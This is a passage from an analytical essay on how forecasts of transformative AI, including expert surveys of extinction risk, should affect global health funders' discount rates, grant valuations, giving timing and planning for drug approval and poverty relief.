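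To see how much rates would rise, suppose a bond pays $100 in 30 years, after inflation, and sells for $55, a real rate of 2 percent. Investors then come to believe there is a 20 percent chance that the $100 will be worthless to them, because they will be either dead or so rich that it makes no difference. They will pay only $44, and the rate will rise to about 2.8 percent. At a 50 percent chance, the rate is 4.4 percent, and at 80 percent it is 7.6 percent.

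In 2025 the real rate on 30-year US government bonds was around 2.5 percent. It had been slightly below zero in 2021, but most of the rise came in 2022 and 2023, when central banks were fighting inflation. Investors who accepted 2.5 percent probably weren't nearly certain of a transformation within 30 years. But they might have given it a 20 percent chance, which is enough to matter to a charity.

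One further reply is that markets can be wrong, as most forecasters were about maths. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish answered that anyone who thinks so can profit by borrowing cheaply or betting against long-term bonds, though such a bet may lose money for years before other investors agree. The other reply is that low rates are compatible with a transformation that most savers expect to lose from. If AI enriches a few owners and everyone else fears for their job, most people will want to save more, which pushes rates down.

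### Why change may be slow, especially in poor countries

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even very capable AI would take decades to change the economy. They separate inventing a method from the later steps of building useful products, persuading people to adopt them and reorganising work around them. Electricity went through the same steps. Factory owners who swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained little at first, and the large gains came decades later, when they redesigned whole factories around electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution and regulation to slow adoption further in places where mistakes could do serious harm, such as hospitals.

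Several economists in the Forecasting Research Institute study made the same point about electricity, cars and personal computers. Shopping shows small signs of it too. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Instant Checkout, which Walmart piloted, produced underwhelming results, while about half the users of Walmart's own app have tried the assistant inside it. People adopted AI more readily where it fitted into something they already used.

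One reply is that adoption is already beating expectations. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and Todd notes that they passed $100 billion by July. But a company can pay for a lot of AI without reorganising its work. A better reply is that AGI, unlike an electric motor, could reorganise the work. A new company staffed mostly by AI would have no existing employees to retrain and could take customers from slower rivals. This seems convincing for software and accounting, but much less so for a hospital, which would still need buildings, nurses, permits and the trust of its patients.

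Slow diffusion matters most for poor countries because they have more of the steps left to complete. Around 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity. A clinic without reliable power or a steady drug supply gains little from a better diagnosis. Low wages also make automation less attractive. Under LEAP's definition, a system can count as AGI while costing five times as much as the worker it replaces. Suppose an accountant costs $50 an hour in the United States and $2 in Malawi. A system that costs $250 an hour could count as AGI, but its price would have to fall 125-fold to compete with the accountant in Malawi.

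Metaculus forecasters don't seem to expect AGI to end extreme poverty quickly. Their median forecast is that 6.5 percent of people will be living in extreme poverty five years after AGI, or about 570 million of the 8.8 billion people they expect to be alive then. Few people have answered these questions, so the estimate is rough.

### Whether the result is good or catastrophic

AI researchers have become more worried. In the December 2024 survey, the median chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023. According to Portfolio, about a quarter of respondents put the chance at 25 percent or more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes the 2023 survey, in which 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of that group still gave extremely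 bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

In 2026 some well-known researchers gave more urgent warnings. In September Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, called a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) also quotes him saying that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

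Forecasters give lower figures. On Metaculus, 168 people put the chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI at 1 percent. An earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament produced an estimate of nearly 3 percent for extinction from AI this century, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). Part of the gap arises because the researchers' 10 percent also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose power. Forecasters also have little incentive to estimate extinction risk accurately, because nobody can win points on a forecasting site for correctly predicting extinction.

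A study by MIT FutureTech, a research group, reports much higher figures. The 272 experts in the study judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk were each more than 10 percent likely to turn catastrophic without further precautions. But the study's definition of a catastrophe includes any event that costs more than $100 billion, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). A single severe hurricane can cost that much. The study is a reason to prepare for serious disruption, but it is not evidence that extinction is likely.

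The difference between a 1 percent and a 10 percent chance of extinction from AI may matter less than it seems. Even 1 percent would be an enormous danger to 8 billion people, so either figure could justify work on AI safety. A 10 percent chance would reduce the expected value of a malaria charity's later benefits by only about a tenth.

### Who gets the benefits

Most of the evidence on distribution concerns the United States. If AI progresses rapidly, the economists in the Forecasting Research Institute study expect the richest tenth of Americans to own 75 percent of the country's wealth in 2030 and 80 percent in 2050, a share last seen in 1939. They also expect the proportion of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 55 percent in 2050, with AI causing about half of the drop. IDM reports that the experts in the MIT FutureTech study still put five risks above 10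 percent when they assumed cost-effective precautions. These included inequality and unemployment, along with the concentration of power.

PC Gamer's *DeepMind CEO makes big brain claims* describes an interview in which Hassabis predicted "radical abundance" but called its fair distribution "more of a political question". If distribution is a political question, better benchmark scores cannot settle it. A US tax on AI companies could support every American and still send nothing to Malawi. Some people in AI policy have proposed a windfall clause, a company's advance promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. On Metaculus, 41 forecasters gave a 1 percent chance that such a clause would have come into effect by five years after AGI. Anyone who expects AI to make aid unnecessary needs to explain how else the money would reach the poor.

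### Does the exact date matter?

Some campaigners think people who worry about AI spend too much time on timelines. They argue that a good plan should work across a wide range of dates, and that a plan is too fragile if a small change in the forecasts would overturn it.

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two well-known AI forecasters, moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026, according to FutureSearch. A charity that changed its plans each time might have begun a slower project in 2025 and dropped it a few months later. People also mistake a median for a deadline. A median of 2030 leaves a 50 percent chance that AGI comes later, so a project that finishes in 2032 may still be well worth doing.

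The range of predicted dates can matter more than the median. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast when AI will be so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. If development goes as fast as technically feasible, Kokotajlo's median is November 2027 and Lifland's is January 2030. But the date by which they are 90 percent confident it will happen is April 2030 for Kokotajlo and October 2070 for Lifland. That forty-year gap should matter far more to a twenty-year programme than the two-year gap between their medians.

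It is easiest to make a project robust to changes in the forecast when it helps people immediately and every year after, as bed nets do. It is much harder when the project achieves nothing until it is complete, such as a vaccine that needs eight years of trials, because a shift of two or three years can decide whether it finishes in time. A foundation choosing how much money to keep for the 2040s faces a similar problem. Small changes also add up. JLW Newsletter's *AGI Timelines* (2026) reports that in 2020 the Metaculus median forecast for AGI was 2060, and that by February 2026 it was 2031. Someone who had dismissed each change as too small to matter would still be planning for 2060.

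Even a plan that doesn't depend on when AGI arrives can depend on one of the other predictions. A campaign to secure poor countries a share of AI profits could be worthwhile whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2045, but those countries would have little need for it if the gains spread to them anyway.

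## How does a forecast change the value of a grant?

To find a grant's expected value, a funder can treat each possible future as a scenario with its own probability. With only two scenarios, the calculation is:

expected value = (chance of no transition × value without one) + (chance of a transition × value with one)

A "transition" here means that transformative AI arrives and changes the conditions the grant depends on. Timelines affect the probabilities in the formula, and beliefs about what AI will do affect the values. Suppose a grant to a college that trains bookkeepers would do 100 units of good in an ordinary future, but only 20 if AI took over most bookkeeping. A funder who puts the chance of that at 30 percent would value the grant at 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20, or 76 units. At 60 percent, the value falls to 52. Another funder might accept the 30 percent but expect the training to be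 worthless after a transition, and so value the grant at 70. The two funders disagree about the demand for bookkeepers after a transition, so a forecast of when AGI will arrive could not settle their disagreement.

### A worked example

Many grants pay out over decades, so a funder needs to know how likely it is that the transition will have happened by each year. This example uses invented numbers and assumes that the chance of a transition is the same every year, with an even chance of one within five years. The chance that it still hasn't happened is then 50 percent after five years, 25 percent after ten and 12.5 percent after fifteen. The yearly rate is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the median wait of 5 years, or 0.139. The average wait is 1 divided by that rate, or 7.2 years, which is longer than the median because a few of the possible waits are very long.

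Now take a grant that raises someone's income by the same amount every year for 40 years, and assume the gain is worth nothing after the transition. The number of useful years to expect is:

expected years = average wait × chance that the transition comes within the 40 years

The second factor corrects for waits longer than 40 years, since the gain would have ended by then anyway. Forty years is eight times the 5-year median, so the chance of no transition in that time is (1/2)^8, or 1 in 256. The expected gain therefore lasts 7.2 × 255/256 years, still about 7.2, or 18 percent of the original 40. With a 20-year median, the average wait is 28.9 years and the chance of a transition within 40 years is three quarters, so the expected gain lasts 21.6 years, or 54 percent of the original.

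A grant that saves a child's life today works differently, because a transition cancels the child's remaining years only if it kills the child. Suppose the child has 60 years ahead and the transition has a 10 percent chance of being fatal. In the 90 percent of cases where the child survives, the child lives all 60 years, which contributes 0.9 × 60 = 54 years. In the other 10 percent, the child lives until the transition, 7.2 years on average, which contributes 0.1 × 7.2, or about 0.7 years. The expected total is 54.7 years, or 91 percent of 60.

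If the two grants looked equally good before the funder thought about AI, the life-saving grant now does five times as much good as the income-raising one. With a 20-year median, it does 1.7 times as much. Short timelines therefore give a funder a reason to move money within global health from raising incomes to preventing deaths.

The result depends on the assumptions, some more than others:

| What the grant does | Value kept, 5-year median | Value kept, 20-year median |
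|---|---|---|
| Raises income for 40 years, worthless after the transition | 18% | 54% |
| Raises income for 40 years, starting ten years from now | 4% | 38% |
| Raises income for 40 years, worth half as much after the transition | 59% | 77% |
| Raises income for 40 years, and the transition takes ten years to reach the household | 43% | 72% |
| Saves a child, 10% chance that the transition is fatal | 91% | 94% |
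| Saves a child, 50% chance that it is fatal | 56% | 71% |
| Saves a child, 90% chance that it is fatal | 21% | 48% |
| Saves a child, 10% chance that it is fatal, otherwise adds 20 years of life | 121% | 120% |

The income grant loses the most value when its benefits start late, as with deworming, where a child treated at eight will not earn a wage for years. The grant is worth more if transformative AI is slow to reach the people it helps. In the comments on a 2022 forum post, MichaelStJules pointed out that transformative AI might take years to have much effect on the poorest countries. Another commenter, RobertM, expected the lag to make little difference unless some scientific problems were very hard to solve. The slow spread of electricity and earlier technologies supports MichaelStJules's view. If the median forecast for transformative AI is five years away, a ten-year lag more than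 doubles the value of the income gain.

MichaelStJules also noticed that a saved life could become more valuable if AI improves health and lengthens lives, as in the last row of the table. The chance of catastrophe lowers that value, but with a five-year median, the saved life still keeps a larger share of its value than the income gain does unless the chance of a fatal transition exceeds about 93 percent.

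A constant yearly chance of a transition is a crude assumption, because it makes the coming year the most likely year for it. Someone who is sure that no transition will happen for three years should count those years in full.

### Projects that gain value

The formula can also raise a grant's value. One example in the discussion of *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless* was a project that makes it harder to buy the ingredients for a biological weapon. The project does only modest good while the main obstacle is knowing how to make the weapon, but it becomes much more important if AI removes that obstacle. Suppose it does 50 units of good now and would do 300 if the obstacle were removed, and the funder thinks there is a 40 percent chance of that happening. The project's expected value is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 300 = 150, three times the estimate that ignores AI.

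Chris Conrad, who makes grants for alternatives to meat, thinks funders outside AI are missing projects that would be especially valuable if transformative AI comes soon. In *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* (2026), Conrad suggested that some of these could then do ten to a hundred times as much good as a funder normally requires. Conrad considered a 25 to 60 percent chance of transformative AI within five years reasonable. At 25 percent, a project that does ten times the normal requirement if it arrives by then, and no good otherwise, would on average do two and a half times the requirement.

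Conrad drew a comparison with the 2024 American election. Donald Trump had roughly an even chance of winning, yet most global health and climate funders did not prepare for a second term, and the dismantling of the US aid agency caught them off guard. Even without predicting the winner, they could have seen that some preparation was worthwhile.

### The discount rate charities already use

Global health funders have long allowed for upheavals such as AI in their calculations. In an internal note, GiveWell (2020) set a discount rate of 4 percent a year for future income gains. It attributed 1.7 points to rising incomes, which make extra money less valuable later, and 0.9 points to benefits such as better nutrition that probably compound over time. The other 1.4 points covered the chance that a catastrophe, political instability or a major change in the structure of the economy would prevent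 the expected gains. GiveWell did not discount the benefit of preventing deaths. It considered the 4 percent rate uncertain, and one of the two people who worked on it preferred 6 percent.

At 1.4 percent a year, the chance of an upheaval reaches 50 percent after about 50 years. OscarD (2022), in *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, objected that this rate was incompatible with what many AI safety researchers believed. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra had recently put a 50 percent chance on transformative AI by 2040, which works out at 3.8 percent a year if the chance is constant. A survey of AI experts with a median date of 2059 implied 1.9 percent. OscarD estimated that raising GiveWell's total rate to 7 percent to reflect Cotra's date would cut the value of deworming by about 45 percent, and that raising the rate to 5 percent to reflect the survey would cut the value by 19 percent.

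Others came to milder conclusions. Sanjay Joshi of SoGive, a group that analyses charities, tentatively preferred a total of 4.8 percent, mostly because of a higher estimate of catastrophic risk, and calculated that deworming would lose about 15 percent. GiveWell commissioned a review of the rate in 2023, and Rethink Priorities' *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* tentatively recommended keeping the 1.4 percent because it was roughly in line with other estimates. Agreement with other estimates is a reasonable standard for ordinary upheavals, but it doesn't help a funder who thinks AI makes the next few decades unlike the ones those estimates describe.

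Deworming is so sensitive to the discount rate because most of its estimated benefit comes from decades of higher earnings. *GiveWell misuses discount rates* compares it with GiveWell's other charities, whose estimated value depends more on preventing deaths and so changes much less with the rate. Their value still changes somewhat, because GiveWell's estimate for every charity includes some long-term income.

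Existing discounting also reduces the effect of AI, because the distant years that a transition would take away already count for less. If a funder applies the 4 percent discount first, the 40-year income gain in the worked example keeps 28 percent of its discounted value under a five-year median forecast, compared with 18 percent if every year counts equally.

Some funders might prefer to reduce the value of every grant outside AI by the same percentage. Rethink Priorities does something close to this in a fund that uses an explicit model to divide donations among causes. The model combines several worldviews. *Cross Cause Fund our first distribution round* explains that, under worldviews with a meaningful probability of a near-term AI catastrophe, the model reduces the value of every fund that doesn't directly address AI risk, by default by 40 percent. A team member chose this figure after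 informally asking several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, and hopes to replace it with something that distinguishes between causes and time periods.

That would be an improvement. Under a five-year median, a 40 percent cut is far too small for the income grant in the worked example and far too large for saving the child's life. Yet raising the cut to 90 percent barely changes the fund's overall split. Little more money goes to AI, because the model also allows for diminishing returns and for donors who dislike long shots.

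### Fast and slow projects

A funder spending a budget over many years has to decide how to divide it between quick results and lasting ones. In July 2022 Tristan Cook published a model of this choice for funders of global health and animal welfare. "Fast" projects help at once and then stop, like pain relief, or paying people to eat fewer animal products if they return to their old diet afterwards. "Slow" projects help in the first year and for many years after, like schooling or an animal welfare law. Cook thought that most of the best projects in these fields were slow, but that some fast ones might do more good in the first year than the slow ones.

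If AGI were certainly a year away, and slow projects did nothing after it, all the money should go to fast ones. Nobody is likely to be that certain, so the model looks for the spending plan that does the most good on average over all the possible dates. In simplified yearly form, it works like this:

money left = last year's money + investment returns − fast spending − slow spending

lasting benefits = what remains of last year's lasting benefits + new ones from slow spending

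value of the year = (fast benefits + lasting benefits) × chance of no AGI yet × ordinary discount

Returns diminish on both kinds of spending, and the lasting benefits fade at a rate the user chooses. Nothing that happens after AGI counts, on the assumption that everyone will be either dead or rich. The ordinary discount accounts for dangers other than AI and the chance that good opportunities run out.

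Cook then added a chance that the funder learns AGI is one year away and spends everything left on fast projects. This warning gives savings a use they would not otherwise have, since money unspent when AGI arrives is wasted.

In Cook's first case, AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2040 and a 75 percent chance by 2061. The best fast project does five times as much good in its first year as the best slow one, but only a quarter as much in the long run. Capital grows by 5 percent a year, the ordinary discount is 3 percent, returns diminish equally for both kinds of project, and the chance of a warning is 50 percent. The best plan funds both kinds of project. Some of the fast spending has nothing to do with AI and happens only because the funder has already paid for the best slow projects. When Cook moved the AGI dates to 50 percent by 2030 and 75 percent by 2040, and changed nothing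 else, fast spending rose.

By these ratios, if the slow project does 1 unit of good in its first year, it does 20 in total, spread over decades, and the fast project does 5. Suppose the slow project's benefits fade by 5 percent a year and the chance of AGI is the same every year. With Cook's 3 percent discount, the slow project's total falls below 5 only if the median date for AGI is less than about six years away. A funder with a ten-year median should still put the first dollar into the slow project, though a later dollar might go to a fast one.

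Cook tentatively concluded that funders should include AGI in their estimates for slow projects, spend somewhat sooner than they otherwise would, and consider preparing fast projects that could absorb a lot of money after a warning. Cook also warned that the model was sensitive to its inputs and meant for illustration. For example, it assumes that opportunities to do good stay the same from year to year, which is least likely to be true in the years just before AGI.

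### Would anyone who believed this spend the money on pain relief?

The most forceful objection in the comments was about the funder the model describes, who becomes convinced that AGI is close and responds by spending heavily on quick improvements in welfare instead of trying to influence what happens next. Jackson Wagner wrote that this "almost seems like parody". Wagner could think of two reasons a funder might do this. The funder might want to build effective altruism's reputation so that it could do more for AI safety later, or might believe that nothing can be done about AGI. Wagner found both reasons shaky, and supposed that most funders in these fields thought AGI this century was too unlikely to affect their calculations.

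Thomas Kwa doubted that, and guessed that many people either treat AGI and global health as unrelated subjects ("separate magisteria") or don't expect to make progress on AI safety. Cook replied that global health and animal welfare are worthwhile in their own right, and expected fast spending to seem less strange as AGI came closer. In 2026, Dicentra raised a similar objection to Conrad, finding it odd to accept very short timelines without reconsidering whether to work on AI. Conrad agreed, and admitted that not switching might be a form of denial, but thought that most grantmakers for animals or global health would be worse at AI grants than someone with years of experience in the field.

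Wagner's objection is a good one for a foundation that could move its whole budget. It is weaker for a team that can only fund global health, or a donor who can't judge AI safety projects, because they still have to choose between fast and slow grants. Wagner later said that the comment was aimed at giant donors and that anyone giving to effective global health charities was doing something admirable.

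Another commenter suggested projects that would keep people alive until a friendly superintelligence could take over. HIV treatment might be too expensive to fund for a lifetime but worth funding for a year, and a cheap mosquito net that lasts a year might be better value than a durable one. The commenter had not worked out the costs. These projects would work fast and have a very large lasting benefit. Cook's model leaves out that combination because nothing in it has any value after AGI.

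### Giving now or later

The transition could also reduce the value of money that a donor has not yet given. Suppose such money becomes useless when the transition happens, and opportunities to give stay equally good until then. With a five-year median, a dollar saved for one year has an 87 percent chance of still being useful. If it earns 5 percent after inflation, its expected value after that year is 0.87 × $1.05, or about 91 cents, so giving now is better. With a 20-year median, the expected value is just over $1.01, and waiting is slightly better. Giving now and waiting are equally good at a median of about 14 years.

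*Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (ScienceMon, 2025) reached the same conclusion without the arithmetic. ScienceMon, a biologist who works on lung disease and has pledged to give to charity, reasoned that nobody will be around to help in 2040 if superintelligence goes horribly, and nobody will need much help if it goes wonderfully, so both outcomes favour giving to global health soon. Chow and colleagues' argument about interest rates also relied on good and bad outcomes having the same implication.

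The argument fails if futures between the two extremes are likely enough. Suppose a donor can give $1,000 now or let it grow to about $2,000 by 2040, with a 10 percent chance that everyone will be dead by then, a 40 percent chance that nobody will need the money, and a 50 percent chance that a dollar will do as much good as it does today. The expected value of saving is then about 0.5 × $2,000, or $1,000, the same as giving now, even though the two extremes have a combined probability of 50 percent.

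Caleb Maresca described a future that would favour saving. AI might replace almost all human labour, so that wealth after AGI depended mostly on wealth before it. Billions of people could be out of work with no savings while returns on capital soared, and a donor who had saved would have more to give when people needed it most. If that future accounts for 20 of the 50 percentage points, and the $1,000 grows to $10,000 in it, saving is worth 0.3 × $2,000 + 0.2 × $10,000, or $2,600. Donors might also save to help animals, because a future that is wonderful for people might still contain factory farms.

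*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models how such an incentive would affect interest rates. Households expect their share of the future AI workforce to depend on their wealth when the transition comes, so they compete to save. They also expect to be much richer later, which would normally make them save less. One-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without the competition, even though households accept lower returns on productive capital to increase their share. After the transition, with growth assumed to be 30 percent a year, interest rates settle at about 35 percent.

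Cook guessed that money would not be useful after AGI, because humans would most likely lose power or die out, and even the good futures would probably be too strange for a private fortune to matter much. Wagner agreed that money would eventually stop mattering but expected a period in between, when AI would be changing society quickly and ordinary people could still affect the result. Donors would know more by then about what needed money, but other people would know more too.

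In models of AI safety spending, the best rate depends heavily on whether money left over after AGI is still worth something. Dickens (2021), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, assumed that it would be if the AGI was friendly. Shorter timelines then raised spending modestly, from a peak of about 3 percent of capital a year with a 2050 median to 5 percent with a ten-year median. In an earlier version, leftover money had no value, and the best plan was sometimes to spend the whole budget at once. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, counted only the chance that AGI goes well. The best spending rates in their model ranged from 5 to 35 percent a year, with the highest for a 2030 median and a very hard safety problem. They estimated that AI safety funders were spending at most 3 percent.

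They also tested a "fire alarm", a period just before AGI when funders know it is coming. In their results the alarm increased early spending, although one might expect it to favour saving, since funders could hold their money until it sounded.

Dickens (2026) later built a simpler model for a personal charitable fund in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*. It assumes that money stops mattering at the "singularity", the point when AI remakes the world, and that a donor who knew the date would give an equal amount every year until then. Early gifts have longer to compound, while later ones benefit from better information. A donor who thinks the date is equally likely to be five or ten years away can split the fund in half, giving one half away evenly over five years and the other over ten. That comes to 15 percent of the original fund each year for the first five years and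 5 percent a year for the next five. With a seven-year median and a realistic spread of dates, Dickens would give about 20 percent in the first year and less each year after that.

OscarD replied that the model left out investment returns, which might be 50 to 100 percent a year for funds that bet on AI. If AI, robotics and chips make up 3 percent of the world's capital now and nearly all of it later, owning a share of those industries would multiply a donor's money about thirtyfold. Dickens, who assumes returns of 5 percent, answered that a few years of spectacular returns are no reason to expect more, since other investors can see them too. Stocks that do especially well for three to five years have tended to do worse than the market afterwards.

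Large donors face the same dispute. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a conversation about early-stage research, MacAskill and Davidson made the case for holding most philanthropic money until AI is rapidly improving itself. They thought returns of 10 to 100 times were plausible by then. AI workers could also fill the jobs that charities struggle to hire for, and research would become very cheap. A tenfold return would offset up to a 90 percent chance that the money turned out to be useless. MacAskill worried, though, that good philanthropy might depend on real-world learning that AI labour could not speed up.

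A draft by MacAskill suggested a large donor might give away about 5 percent of their budget before the end of 2029. In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) preferred 30 to 50 percent, partly because other future donors also own AI stocks. Someone who gives $1 billion this year might provide half of all philanthropic funding. If that money instead grows tenfold, other donors' money will too, and $10 billion could be 1 percent of a $1 trillion total.

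Carol N's comparison assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to their share of the total, however large the total is. That exaggerates the advantage of giving now, because a trillion dollars a year should do more good than two billion. If quadrupling the total doubles the good it does, giving now is still better, but less than three times better rather than fifty. Carol N's other point, that organisations need years to learn and grow, does not depend on this assumption and seems stronger. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticised MacAskill's advice much more harshly, arguing that by then either humanity will have lost or there will be plenty of money.

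MacAskill and Davidson themselves think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, and OscarD conceded that the AI funds with the highest returns are hard to get into without being very wealthy. Another reason to give early is that charities may soon receive much more money from other donors. *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* gives the example of a charity that expects $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year, once employees of AI companies can sell their shares. A donor with $200,000 could increase this year's budget by 20% or next year's by 2%.

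## What would change in global health and development?

Coefficient Giving, the largest grantmaker in effective altruism, thinks AI progress in the coming years could be transformative, but it conceded in June 2026 that "the vast majority" of its work on health, science and economic growth "isn't focused on that possibility". Its *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* invited people to apply for a share of $10 million to $30 million. The sum is small beside the roughly $1 billion that GiveWell expected to commit in 2026, but research, policy work and new organisations, which the funder mostly hopes to support, need far less money than a supply of bed nets.

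The request covers futures that break with past trends but leave people alive and still in need of help. A plan to help Malawi's drug regulator cope with ten times as many new medicines would qualify. The request excludes projects that merely use AI as a tool in clinics, schools or farming, such as a chatbot for nurses. Coefficient Giving calls these "AI for good" and will keep supporting them through its ordinary grants. The request also excludes work on extinction and similar catastrophes, which belongs to Coefficient Giving's separate AI fund.

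The funder sketches four futures, which could overlap. In each, AI either makes something scarce plentiful or takes away something people relied on, and a different shortage then holds people back. A funder who sees the new shortage coming can start addressing it early, which matters because trial sites, regulators and tax systems take years to build.

### When discovery is no longer the hard part

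In the most hopeful scenario for health, AI greatly speeds up biomedical research and delivers cures or good treatments for many diseases. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called this a "compressed 21st century" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He thought powerful AI could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years.

When AI speeds up drug discovery, it doesn't speed up approval or delivery, so these become the bottlenecks. A pill that cured tuberculosis in a week would help no one in Malawi until the country's regulator approved it, a manufacturer sold it at a price the health ministry could pay, and a clinic had both the pill and someone to prescribe it. A funder could start now on agreements about patents and access for drugs that AI discovers, and could design "pull" funding, in which donors promise to buy a treatment if somebody develops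 it. Rethink Priorities expects that without such incentives, AI drug discovery will keep favouring diseases whose sufferers can pay. Neglected tropical diseases cause about 12 percent of the world's disease burden but attract less than 1 percent of research spending.

Governments in low-income countries spend about $17 per person a year on health, while an essential package of care would cost $79. These figures come from *New AI Philanthropy Should Fund Country Health Partnerships, Not Just Interventions*, a blog post by the Center for Global Development, a think tank that studies global poverty. These governments already cannot afford many existing treatments, and a new cure would compete with those for funding. Somebody has to decide which treatments to fund first, and India's agency for making these comparisons completed only 30 assessments in four years.

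The post proposes spending $50 million a year to help about 30 countries build similar agencies, and assumes half the attempts would fail. It estimates a return of five to 43 times the cost, but its author has long managed a network that does this work, which is a reason for caution about the estimate. Still, a country with many new treatments arriving would need such an agency more than it does today, and AI could help its few analysts work faster.

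Amodei was more hopeful about delivery. He suggested that within five to ten years of powerful AI, people in poor countries could be healthier than people in rich countries are now, and pointed to smallpox, which vaccination campaigns eradicated in the 1970s. But smallpox was an unusually easy case, because one dose of a vaccine that survived tropical heat protected a person for years. A weak health system could quickly deliver a cure like that, but not a drug that patients must take every day, with regular blood tests.

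Coefficient Giving also describes a less even future, in which AI speeds up reading the literature, choosing targets in the body and designing molecules, but does much less for laboratory work, clinical trials, regulatory review and manufacturing. In an invented example, a new drug takes twelve years, with five for discovery, six for trials and one for approval. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the total falls to seven and a half years. Making discovery ten times faster again would save only another five months, whereas halving the length of the trials would save three years. The queue for trials would also grow. If laboratories produce ten times as many promising drugs and trial sites can test only as many as before, nine out of ten drugs will have to wait.

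A funder who expects this would pay for trial sites in low- and middle-income countries (LMICs), for training regulators, and for health data on populations that existing databases leave out. A cheaper first step, which Coefficient Giving suggests for a grant of under $100,000, is to have someone who has developed drugs map which stages AI can speed up and which it can't. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* gives the example of a company that discovers medicines with AI and then runs short of capacity for human trials. It also illustrates the need for local data with a model that British developers built to triage suspected COVID-19 patients, which performed much worse on data from Vietnam, where the patients were different.

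Amodei doubted that trials would slow medicine so much. Trials are slow partly because most new drugs don't work very well, and a weak effect is hard to distinguish from chance. If a drug's effect is half as large, its trial needs roughly four times as many participants to detect it. If AI designs drugs that cure nearly everyone, their trials could be small and quick, and Amodei cited the COVID vaccines that regulators approved in nine months. This is a good argument about the size of trials, but it applies less to their length. A trial of a malaria vaccine has to wait for the season when mosquitoes spread malaria, and it takes at least three years to learn whether protection lasts that long.

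Trial sites in poor countries are among the safer investments in the request. They would be useful in both of these futures, and also if AI falls short of expectations, because drugs developed without AI need trials too.

### Growth that may not reach the poor

In Coefficient Giving's third scenario, AI automates research and much of the world's labour, and the economy grows explosively. Ending poverty then becomes technically possible, but the political will to share the gains and the means to deliver them are scarce.

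By a rough calculation, the world could easily afford to end extreme poverty after AGI. Metaculus forecasters expect about 570 million people to be in extreme poverty five years after AGI. If each of them is a dollar a day short of the poverty line, closing the gap would cost $208 billion a year. If a world economy of roughly $120 trillion grew by 30 percent in a year, it would add $36 trillion, and closing the gap would take about 0.6 percent of that growth.

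But somebody would have to agree to pay it, and somebody else would have to find 570 million people and send them the money. Coefficient Giving suggests that a small team could work out the law, governance and politics of a new global institution to do this before anyone needs it. Mousa (2026), who helps choose causes at the funder, compared such an institution to Gavi, which pays for vaccines in poor countries, and the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Coefficient Giving's request also mentions filling gaps in digital identity and payment systems. These have to be in place before a windfall arrives, because a country can't register its whole population in a month.

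The World Bank's forecasts are very different from this scenario. In its most optimistic case for the 2020s, AI raises potential growth from 1.2 to 3.6 percent a year in advanced economies, and from 4.1 to 4.9 percent in developing ones. Both groups would be richer, but developing countries would catch up more slowly. They would take about 55 years to halve the ratio of advanced economies' output to their own, compared with about 25 years at the growth rates without AI.

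Rich countries are expected to gain more productivity from AI mainly because they use it more, with adoption accounting for about two thirds of the difference. AI has spread across borders quickly, and middle-income countries produced half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. But by April 2025, nearly 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries had adopted it, compared with 0.7 percent in low-income countries, where far fewer people are online. In the World Bank's baseline projection, the gap in AI use between high-income countries and the rest grows from 24 percentage points in 2025 to 46 in 2035.

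According to the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, provided that governments quickly close gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions. But an extra 0.8 points of growth a year would make an economy only 8 percent larger after ten years than it would otherwise be, so the claim makes more sense if it is about expertise. Training enough doctors, agronomists and accountants takes generations, and AI could give villagers some of their knowledge by phone much sooner. That could improve many lives even if average incomes stayed far below those of rich countries.

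Amodei's essay describes what he called a dream scenario, in which developing economies grow by 20 percent a year. Income per person in sub-Saharan Africa could then rise from about $2,000 to about $12,000 in ten years, close to China's level when he wrote. At the World Bank's 4.9 percent, it would reach about $3,200. Neither projection accounts for population growth. Amodei expected AI to cure most diseases, but he was much less confident that it would make poor countries rich, because economies are complicated and full of human constraints, including corruption, that intelligence alone may not remove.

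### When the route out of poverty closes

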